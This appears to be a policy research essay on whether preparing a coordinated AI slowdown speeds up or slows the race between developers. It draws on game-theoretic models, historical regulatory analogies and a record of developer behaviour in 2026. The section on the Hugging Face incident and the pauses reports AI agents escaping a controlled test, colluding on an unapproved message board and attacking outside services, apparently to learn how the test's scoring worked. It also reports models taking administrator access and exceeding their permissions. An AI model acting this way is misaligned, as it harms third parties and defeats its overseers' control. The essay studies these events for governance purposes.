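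The window shrinks in every case Gan examines in which the country has any time to respond at the start, so this result is more robust than any particular date. The problem is worse between close rivals. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement can then begin unless the cost is reduced from its original level, and halving it is enough.

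The leading American companies are close rivals, so if Gan's reasoning applies to them, they would need closer monitoring than two countries with a wide gap between them. That monitoring may also be much easier to provide, since an evaluator with a desk inside the company is better placed to look for a forbidden training run than a spy or a foreign inspector.

### Capabilities that look weak or temporary

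Developers won't be deterred by a capability they think can't be used. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the law will permit a slowdown when it is needed, a 60% chance that inspectors could verify it, and a 70% chance that others could respond to cheating in time. If these are independent, r is only about 0.13, far below the 0.63 required for deterrence.

The same doubt makes developers less likely to speed up before a slowdown, so announcing a plan with little chance of working should change their behaviour little in either direction. As the missing parts are put in place, the argument over who would gain from a slowdown matters much more.

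The incentives are different if developers expect the capability to expire. In Gan's example, if inspectors keep their effort at the level needed on the first day, their chance of catching a new secret project in time falls from 32% to about 24% by month 12 and 17% by month 24. A country that intends to cheat may do better to comply at first, let its compute grow, and start when it is harder to catch. A rival that expects this has a reason to move earlier. Gan's model covers one review at a time, so it does not show how much earlier countries would act.

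Using the level of monitoring needed in month 18 from the start would use up almost the entire benefit of the agreement. Gan suggests tightening the standard for detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. An earlier restart gives developers a definite date to prepare for. Limiting the growth of compute would address the cause directly, because in the model the window shrinks as the follower gets more chips to use each month. If both sides also stopped adding chips, an advance in month 24 would take as long as one on the first day.

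## How firms and states behave before an expected limit

No government has imposed a coordinated slowdown on AI developers, so nobody can observe how they behave before one. The nearest evidence comes from businesses that expected other rules. Some landowners in North Carolina cut down trees before habitat rules could apply to them. American power plants mostly did not hurry before a limit on sulphur pollution. Chemical companies reduced their emissions although no law required it.

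### Landowners who cut their trees early

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids harming a listed animal, and for decades the government has counted damage to the animal's habitat as harm. A landowner can therefore lose the right to cut timber where an endangered bird lives, while a neighbour with identical trees and no birds can cut freely.

The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, feeds in pines as young as 30, and may fly up to 15 miles to find a mate or a new home. Guidelines issued in 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. An owner with ageing pines near a colony therefore faced a real risk of restrictions, but could legally remove it by cutting the trees before a bird arrived.

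Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, work out when this would pay. Let g be the chance that a woodpecker moves in, d the chance that officials find it, L what the owner would then lose, and C the cost of cutting before the best time. The owner cuts early if

g × d × L > C

Estimates of L ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 for one colony on 200 acres. If g × d was 10%, the expected loss was $3,000 to $20,000. Cutting early often cost little, because pine grown only for timber is ready to cut at 30 to 35 years. An AI company faces the same choice when it decides whether to pay extra to finish a training run before a slowdown.

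To see whether owners behaved this way, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned forest plots, made in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They counted the woodpecker colonies around each plot and adjusted for the age, value and species of the trees, the productivity of the land and the type of owner. Owners were more likely to harvest where there were many woodpeckers nearby:

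| Age of the trees | Chance of harvest with no colonies within 15 miles | Chance of harvest with 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

With only seven colonies within 15 miles, a 50-year-old stand had a 44.3% chance of being cut, so a slight risk had almost no effect. Going from few colonies to many also lowered the average harvest age by about three years. Lueck and Michael think this average reflects large changes by a small number of owners. For example, it would fall by three years if a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70. One landowner, Ben Cone, had lowered his harvest age from 80 years to 40.

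The result is weaker, and not statistically significant, when they count only colonies within five miles. They suggest that some of the closest plots may already have been under restrictions, which would hide the effect. The plots with the most woodpeckers also lay in one region, the Sandhills, and the study had no data on how far each plot was from a sawmill, so some of the extra cutting there could have been done for ordinary commercial reasons.

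The rush was modest. Lueck and Michael estimate that owners in the southern coastal plain cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres in six years, at most 1.6% of the pine old enough for woodpeckers. In ideal conditions, that land could have held 25 to 76 colonies. The same law stopped other owners from cutting trees where woodpeckers already lived, and they could not tell which effect was larger. A limit that prompts a rush could therefore still do more good than harm, in forestry or in AI.

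An earlier analysis, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998), found that industrial landowners reacted to the risk of woodpeckers but other private owners did not. A later working draft, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael 2004), reports little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s, after the government had roughly halved the old pine it required for each colony. The looser rules may have removed the reason to hurry. But the 1990s data came from a survey of 530 non-industrial owners, the group that had shown no response in the earlier analysis, which makes the finding harder to interpret.

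The government also began a programme called Safe Harbor in 1995. According to News From The States, a surveyor counts the woodpeckers when an owner joins, and the owner has to maintain at least that number. If more birds arrive, the owner may remove their trees after giving 60 days' notice. Members therefore need not fear that good habitat will bring new restrictions. Owners join because of that fear, so they would have no need to join if the government stopped treating habitat destruction as harm and they could cut the trees anyway.

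Other evidence suggests that early development is not limited to the woodpecker case. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, estimate that landowners facing habitat protection developed their land about a year sooner than they otherwise would have. Parcels within the habitat also lost value when the government published a map of the area, so buyers evidently expected the restrictions to matter.

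A far larger rush may have followed a proposal for stricter rules on draining wetlands in North Carolina. In 1999, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite, landowners drained and developed 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount of wetland within a few months. A newspaper count is much weaker evidence than the forest study, but if it is roughly right, people rush most when they know that a rule is close and that they still have time to act.

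### The green paradox and acid rain

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that a policy against pollution can increase pollution before it takes effect. Suppose a government announces that power plants will have to burn less coal in five years. Mine owners expect to sell less coal then, so they try to sell more now. The price falls, power plants buy more, and emissions rise in the meantime. Sinn called this the "green paradox".

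The same could happen with AI chips. If governments planned to limit how much computing power developers could use, a chipmaker might cut its prices to sell more beforehand. This requires spare chips or factory capacity. A quota on chip production, as described earlier, would push prices up instead.

Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, ran what they believed was the first empirical test of Sinn's idea. They studied the US Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. The program became law on 15 November 1990, and the cap applied to 263 of the dirtiest generating units from 1 January 1995, so their owners had just over four years' notice of a firm date.

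If Sinn was right, coal should have become cheaper, with the largest price drop for high-sulphur coal, and the affected plants should have burned more coal and switched to coal with more sulphur. Di Maria and colleagues tested this using monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. They compared the affected plants with other plants in the same states. These other plants would not join the programme until 2000, and most had less freedom to increase their pollution.

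Coal prices did fall on the spot market, where plants buy without a long-term contract. The average price was 9% lower in 1990–92 than in 1987–89. The extra discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. But the 9% figure compares different years, so it also includes the effect of anything else that made coal cheaper in the early 1990s. It depends partly on unusually high prices in 1988. Measured from 1989 alone, the drop in the yearly figures is only about half as large.

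The plants facing the 1995 cap did not buy more coal overall than the comparison plants. But those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by roughly 14% to 17% relative to the other plants facing the cap, measured by the energy in the coal. They could take advantage of lower prices, while most plants had contracts that lasted about ten years on average.

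From 1991, the affected plants bought spot coal with roughly 5% to 7% less sulphur than usual, relative to the comparison plants. The shift was strongest where state regulators had to approve a plant's compliance plan in advance. Di Maria and colleagues think these plants were preparing to comply, perhaps by trying out different fuels. An expected limit can therefore lead firms to start doing what it requires before it takes effect, particularly if someone checks their preparations.

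The result offers limited reassurance about AI because the power plants had little ability to rush. Many were old and already running close to full capacity, and four years of extra profit would not have justified expanding an ageing plant. At their fastest, AI developers can build a data centre in a few months, so a four-year warning would leave time for several rounds of construction. With only a few weeks' warning, a developer whose chips were all in use would also have little ability to rush, while a competitor that could rent extra computing power at short notice would be more like the plants that bought on the spot market.

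The programme also gave the plants little reason to hurry. Their emission allowances depended on how much fuel they had burned in 1985–87, before the law passed, so burning more in 1993 would not earn them a larger allowance. Stockpiling coal would not help much either, because they would still need allowances to burn it after 1995.

### Companies that cut emissions before any law

Starting in 1987, American manufacturers had to report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they released. The government published the first figures in June 1989. Releases of 17 of the chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, though no rule limited them.

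*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) argues that the companies were trying to prevent regulation. In its model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to organise a campaign for a stricter law. If companies have already cut enough, the public would gain too little from a stricter law to justify the expense of a campaign.

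The threat of a campaign works best when it is moderate. When organising is very hard, companies face no threat and do nothing. As it becomes easier, they cut more, until preventing a campaign would require such large cuts that a company may prefer to fight it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the same pattern. Suppose a law would cost a company $40 million, a voluntary programme costs $10 million, and the programme doesn't make the law any cheaper to obey.

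| Chance of a law without the programme | Chance of a law with it | Expected cost without the programme | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $2.0 million | $10.4 million |
| 50% | 10% | $20.0 million | $14.0 million |
| 95% | 90% | $38.0 million | $46.0 million |

The company restrains itself only in the middle row, where restraint changes its prospects enough to be worth $10 million. In the bottom row, the law will pass almost regardless of what the company does.

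To test the theory, Maxwell and colleagues compared US states from 1987 to 1992. They gauged the likelihood of regulation in each state by membership in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution might affect who joins or where environmentalists live, they used membership levels predicted from characteristics such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had significantly lower releases of the 17 chemicals per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries.

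Membership is an imperfect measure of the threat. States with many environmentalists may also have customers, employees and local newspapers that put pressure on polluters, and states with more graduates may have newer factories. Companies in those states might have cut emissions even without expecting a law.

The timing fits their explanation somewhat better. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut the 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. It set no penalties. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the request may have signalled that rules could follow. But the agency also offered good publicity and some technical help. Critics also accused it of overstating the programme's results.

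Publishing the figures may have mattered even without a specific threat. Konar and Cohen, cited by Maxwell and colleagues, found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the first figures were published went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This is some of the best evidence that monitoring can change behaviour before anybody imposes a limit. But those figures were public, while much of what an inspector learns inside an AI company stays confidential.

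In the model, companies hold back to prevent a law, so their restraint replaces the limit instead of preparing for it. If AI developers behaved the same way, the prospect of a slowdown might lead them to adopt voluntary safety measures that made Congress less likely to authorise a slowdown. Each company would also prefer that its rivals held back instead, since restraint by one reduces the threat of regulation for all. Maxwell and colleagues find that companies can prevent regulation in more situations when they act together, but a joint promise by AI developers to slow down could break antitrust law.

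### What made people hurry or hold back

The forest, coal and chemical cases have the best evidence, and they differ in several ways that matter:

| | Woodpecker habitat | Acid rain | Toxic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the limit would apply | If a bird moved in and officials found it | On a fixed date | If public pressure led to a law |
| Could hurrying secure a looser limit? | Yes, cleared land escaped the rule | No, the baseline was already past | Unclear, since there was no law yet |
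| Would the gains from hurrying last? | Yes, the owner kept the money from the timber | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Did the people hurrying share the harm? | Very little | Little more than anyone else | Little, apart from bad publicity |
| What happened | Some owners cut early | Little extra coal burned, and some of it cleaner | Emissions fell |

A fixed date was neither necessary nor sufficient for a rush. Landowners cut their trees early without knowing whether a bird would ever come, and most power plants didn't burn more coal even though they knew the date years ahead. The wetlands report suggests that a date can still make a rush worse when people can act quickly and keep what they gain.

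The ways people could avoid the limit mattered more, because a conditional limit can reward either restraint or destruction. A chemical company could make a law less likely by polluting less, while a landowner could keep the woodpecker rules from applying by cutting down the trees.

If developers had to slow down whenever a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, a company might respond by making its models safer or by running fewer tests. Running fewer tests would be like clearing a forest before a woodpecker can settle there. In Lueck and Michael's inequality, better detection (a higher d) gives landowners more incentive to cut early. Having inspectors read every test result could likewise encourage companies to stop testing, unless the tests were compulsory and somebody else chose them.

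The baseline determined whether landowners and power plants gained by acting early. Landowners could avoid the rule entirely by clearing their land, but power plants got no extra allowances for burning more coal. Nobody has settled on a baseline for a coordinated AI slowdown, so for now AI developers' incentives are closer to the landowners'.

Rushing was also more attractive when people could keep the result. Landowners who felled timber early kept the money after the rules changed. A trained model is similar if the company can keep selling it during a slowdown. Chips bought beforehand are like felled timber if the limit is on buying chips, but if the limit is on training, they are more like stockpiled coal, which a power plant could not burn without an allowance.

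The cases provide little evidence about how shared danger affects behavior, because nobody in them risked much personally by hurrying. Landowners' lives did not depend on the woodpecker's survival. An AI developer could be among the victims of a catastrophe it causes, which gives it a reason for caution that these businesses lacked. In Gan's model, though, that reason is not enough to stop the race.

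### Which case AI most resembles

AI development most resembles the woodpecker case, because the expected limit is uncertain, the baseline has not been fixed, and a company can keep much of what it gains by acting early. This suggests that some companies would speed up before a limit, mainly those with a lot to lose and the means to move quickly. The forest study gives little reason to expect every developer to rush, since even with woodpeckers all around, the chance of harvest rose by only about seven percentage points.

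The effect could be larger for AI, because developers compete with each other far more directly than landowners do. A landowner who cuts down his pines doesn't make his neighbour's timber obsolete, but a company that trains a better model before a slowdown can take its rivals' customers. Once one company speeds up, the others can expect to lose more by staying slow.

The rush before an AI slowdown could also be smaller than the landowners' rush. Landowners were choosing when to cut trees that had already grown, whereas AI developers have to buy chips, find electricity and solve research problems. A developer that is already racing as fast as it can has little room to speed up. Hurrying is also expensive for developers, who would have to pay for extra chips to finish a large training run early, while cutting a mature pine a few years early may cost almost nothing.

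The chemical case becomes a better guide if developers believe that caution can prevent a mandatory slowdown. That belief is most plausible while a slowdown is possible but not yet likely. As governments complete the tools for a slowdown and it starts to seem inevitable, caution can no longer prevent it, and a company may decide to finish its largest training runs while it can. The same company could therefore hold back early in the preparation and rush later.

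All of these businesses also answered to a government that could punish them. No authority has that power over the United States and China, so these cases are a much poorer guide to how the two countries would act before a treaty. The stockpiles of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies are believed to have built up are a closer comparison, since American export controls cross a border. But a stockpile alone does not show how much those companies would have bought anyway. Unlike a treaty, export controls also do not restrain the country that imposes them.

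## What developers did in 2026 as readiness grew

The July letter and Amodei's September essay made a coordinated slowdown look at least a little more likely than it had in the spring. If preparing for a slowdown affects the race, the effect should show in what developers trained, released, bought and disclosed between June and early December 2026. The four views lead to different expectations:

| View | Training runs | Releases | Orders for computing power | Disclosure |
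|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness makes racing less profitable | Developers delay or shrink the largest runs | Slower | New orders fall | More care to avoid accidents and report them |
| Willing developers slow together | One developer's pause leads others to pause | Slower at several companies at once | Orders level off together | More, in a form that rivals can check |
| Readiness provokes acceleration | Developers bring runs forward | A rush before the expected limit | Orders rise early | Less, especially about chips and unreleased models |
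| Readiness changes little | Runs follow competition and accidents | As fast as competition demands | Orders follow customers and money | What the law, investors or the press require |

These predictions overlap. A company that stops a training run after an accident may be trying to avoid a wider slowdown, or it may be fixing a fault. The timing and the company's stated reasons help show which motive is more likely, though companies choose which reasons to publish.

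### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

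OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts, for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer and, according to OpenAI's own account in *Path to Astra*, restarted on 28 August. Smaller runs, testing and customer products continued throughout, and OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research.

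The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents could escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

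The public learned of the restart three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates OpenAI's statement to 23 October, so the delay was twice as long as the pause. A rival that had held back in response and relied on OpenAI's announcements could have kept waiting after OpenAI had resumed training.

OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Shelving a release protects the public from a model, but the company can still use it internally and train its successor.

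Anthropic also had failures during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner. An error left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, took administrator access, changed system settings and reached somebody's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which models practise). It described these steps in a post on 31 August.

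Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Adler's distinction affects how to interpret OpenAI's pause. OpenAI stopped after its own failures and restarted after its own repairs, without waiting for a rival to act, as one would expect if readiness changes little. The pause is weaker evidence against the view that willing developers would slow together, because they still had no good way to check on each other. OpenAI said on 30 November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

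The pauses were also short. They lasted two weeks in August and 11 days in September, about 14% of the six months from June to November, and neither covered all of OpenAI's research. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level in mid-August since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Many of these experiments may have been small, or about safety. But a company can pause its largest runs and still run more experiments than before, so announcements of pauses are a poor measure of its pace.

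### Releases in the same months

The companies kept launching models while they were pausing and asking for limits:

| Month | Restraint | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, and Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Grok 4.6 (xAI) |
| September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI), Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
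| October | Anthropic discloses that it has delayed training its next base model | The first of four Gemini 4 models (Google) |
| November | Anthropic says it is holding back new frontier releases | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic), Gemini 4 Neon (Google) |

9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* reports the August release, and Freedom Bunker, a partisan blog hostile to Amodei's plan, reports most of the autumn ones. By the blog's account, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. OpenAI was then two days into its second pause. Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research, replied, "We called for pacing, not pausing," when CNBC asked about the launches.

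The launches provide little evidence of how the companies responded to the letter or the essay, even though they look like a rush. A large training run can take months, and testing follows, so the companies must have decided to build most of these models before either appeared. A developer could have responded to the September essay by releasing a finished model sooner, but it could hardly have produced a new one in ten days.

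Google released its four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and its behaviour looks the least affected by the calls for a slowdown of any company in this record. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the companies to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Meta had held back one of its Muse models, and that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. If so, Meta was restraining itself without wanting to coordinate with other companies.

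The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and one index placed it 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra (Freedom Bunker). Amodei's proposed law would not bind Moonshot, so neither the threat of penalties nor the fear of losing its lead in an American slowdown would have given it a reason to hold back.

### Orders for chips and data centres

A company's orders for computing power are a better sign of what it expects, because it places many of them years before it will use the capacity. A developer that expected a slowdown to leave data centres idle ought to order less or insist on the right to cancel. One that expected a limit based on existing capacity ought to order more computing power soon.

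The largest budgets were growing before the July letter. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had combined capital spending plans of $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In July, Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, and Amazon raised its to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Companies prepare such budgets over months, so a letter published on 28 July can hardly explain them. In late October, Google and Meta were seeking new funding for more data centres, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so the September essay had evidently not led either company to stop expanding.

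Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its stock market listing. Yeni Şafak reports that the company had signed contracts since late 2025 to rent chips and servers for at least $417 billion, which equals almost 13 years of sales at the early 2026 rate. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives a total of $895.4 billion at 30 September, almost all of it for computing power and infrastructure. The lower figure leaves out contracts that Anthropic could cancel or had only planned. Including them would nearly double it, so the difference between the two figures does not show a buying spree.

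Anthropic's prospectus doesn't show the company's total contractual obligations before the July letter. Anthropic first filed confidentially on 1 June, and that draft contained a table for these obligations. But National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found that the table was blank in that draft and stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November, with figures for the end of September. Readers can therefore see the total 18 days after Amodei's essay, but can't compare it with the total in June or July. The company expected to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts.

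Commitments this large are themselves a reason to keep racing. Anthropic has to pay much of the rent whether or not it trains anything, and more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If it launched nothing for six months while its rivals carried on, most of that revenue would be at risk. It would probably lose much less if everybody stopped launching, because customers would have nothing newer to buy. Its contracts therefore make slowing alone very expensive, but they are weak evidence about whether it would accept a joint slowdown.

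### Amodei's November essay

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei again rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but said his company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed five principles for a federal law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out. The law would apply only to companies at the frontier:

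1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before they release it. They report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
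4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. An agency blocks companies from training or deploying models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power.

A law like this would supply most parts of a slowdown capability: monitoring, enforcement and somebody to decide disputes. Companies that obeyed it would not need an agreement with each other. However, the essay doesn't specify the AI capability levels at which an agency would step in, so the most important trigger is still missing.

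The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement while leaving people time to study each new model. Its effect depends on how quickly one generation of models follows another. If a generation would otherwise take D days and developers must wait W days before using it, progress slows by at most W / (D + W):

| Days per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
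|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10% | 33% | 43% |
| 30 | 32% | 67% | 75% |

The same wait slows development far more when generations are short. If AI began to build its successors within days, a 60-day wait would still make each generation take at least two months, which may be why Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. These percentages are upper limits, because developers could keep working with their older models and human researchers during the wait. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, if none of them counted as a much more capable model.

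Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Under Amodei's proposed law, the six waits would total 12 to 18 months, about the extra year or two he asked for in September.

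Amodei also described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. The delay of at least six weeks to its next model applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and begun to keep its most sensitive models on tightly restricted computers. It was also holding back new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse.

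Moving people from capabilities to safety is the most interesting of these steps for the race, because it slows a company's progress every week until the company reverses the move. The delay's effect is easier to overestimate, because METR's central estimate implies that even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still have advanced about 1.7 times as fast over a year as it used to.

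The delay also began before the essay. The October prospectus had already disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect the model from theft. In the essay, Amodei gave alignment as another reason and said that no incident had caused the delay. A company worried about theft would want better security whether or not anybody was preparing for a slowdown, so the delay is weak evidence that readiness was making developers cautious.

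thezvi welcomed the principles but doubted that some of them would have much force. He worries in particular that Meta or xAI could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid. If he is right, the disclosures would give rivals little reason to hold back.

OpenAI published its own statement a few hours after the essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, which society could relax as safety improved. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each level. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman also described to employees three pacing proposals the industry had discussed.

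OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI decided to publish its progress on this measure although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. The view that willing developers would slow down together predicts this kind of disclosure. Rivals could use the figures to see how fast OpenAI is moving, if someone outside the company checks them and they cover unreleased models.

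### Whether anyone hurried to beat a limit

The best evidence of pre-emptive acceleration would be a developer's own statement that it had brought a training run forward, or bought more chips, because it expected a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly gave competition, customers and the benefits of AI as their reasons for moving fast. But a company asking for a slowdown would be embarrassed to admit that it was rushing to get ahead of one, so its silence is weak evidence that it wasn't.

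The "get ahead first" view that Qian heard in Washington comes closest to an open argument for hurrying, but her account does not show that any company sped up because of it.

The companies had several other reasons to move fast. Anthropic filed to go public on 1 June, eight weeks before the July letter, and Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that it intended to list before OpenAI. Its expected valuation then fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, by which time its quarterly growth had slowed from 145% to 45% (Yeni Şafak). A company in that position has good reason to launch a strong model before it sells shares. Anthropic launched its most powerful models on 9 November and listed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days after listing, it announced that it was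 holding back new releases.

Anthropic disclosed the training delay before the listing and warned that pauses could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors. This is some evidence against the cynical view that it raced until it had the money and only then became cautious. The disclosure does not prove much about its motives, though, because companies have to tell investors about serious risks. Outside shareholders will find it hard to force the company to speed up because, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board.

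AI-assisted research explains even more of the speed, perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration by METR's estimate (Freedom Bunker). At the central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, everything else, including any rush to beat a limit, added about 0.18 times the earlier pace. The comparison period also ended in October 2025, so some of the acceleration may well have happened before the letter. Faster progress alone is therefore no sign of a rush, though a rush remains possible because a company in a hurry could give its AI systems more of the research to do. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that Google was also seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

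Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reads Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan. On his reading, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, and it will not go beyond embedded evaluators unless the whole industry does. The delay and the staff moves of November go somewhat beyond that, but Amodei presented his measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The plan Mowshowitz describes would give Anthropic a strong reason to race even if nobody had mentioned a slowdown.

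### Why six months of evidence cannot settle it

There was too little preparation in 2026 to fairly test whether it changes developers' incentives to race. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for coordinated limits and said that companies should not keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer". But as Mink points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist asks for an AI slowdown*, he named no trigger, pause length or settled means of enforcement. By early December some evaluators were working inside the companies and six firms had signed the Accord, but competitors still had no clear legal permission to slow down together.

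In the running example, such preparation should matter little. Suppose r, the chance that the capability works, is 0.13, as in the earlier case of a developer with doubts about all its parts, and w, the chance that somebody wants to use it, is 0.5. The expected gain from racing falls from 10 to about 9.4 if a slowdown destroys most of the lead, and rises to about 10.2 if it protects the lead. A change of 2% to 6% would be very hard to see in an industry where one company's pace has nearly doubled.

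The letter came 15 days after the Hugging Face attack. The attack made a slowdown look more likely, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to stop training and every other developer a reason to check its own systems. If companies became more careful in August, nobody can say how much of the change came from the prospect of a slowdown and how much from alarm at the attack itself.

Most of the race also happens out of public view. Freedom Bunker repeats a report that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more capable than any they have sold. If that is true, the release dates in the table reflect how fast the companies were willing to sell new models, and may be a poor measure of how fast they were improving them.

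Some invented probabilities illustrate how far this record should change anyone's mind. Suppose you start by giving each of the four views a 25% chance. You think that short pauses after accidents, with launches continuing, were 90% likely if readiness provokes acceleration or changes little, 60% likely if it lets willing developers slow together, and 50% likely if it makes racing less profitable. Your confidence should then rise to 31% for acceleration and 31% for little change, and fall to 21% for slowing together and 17% for less profitable racing. If you think preparation was too slight to affect anybody, the record was equally likely under all four views, and you should stay at 25% for each.

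Better data could reveal much more, especially the signing date, delivery date and cancellation terms of each large chip order. Developers who were rushing would sign orders soon after news that made a slowdown more likely, and would pay more for early delivery. Developers worried about idle data centres would instead pay more for the right to cancel.

Companies could also give an outside evaluator their training schedules each quarter, in sealed form to be opened later. Comparing the planned and actual start of each run would show whether the company had started it early or late, and would distinguish a deliberate delay from a missed deadline. Internal test scores and the share of computing power spent on capability research would show whether pausing one kind of training had slowed the company as a whole.

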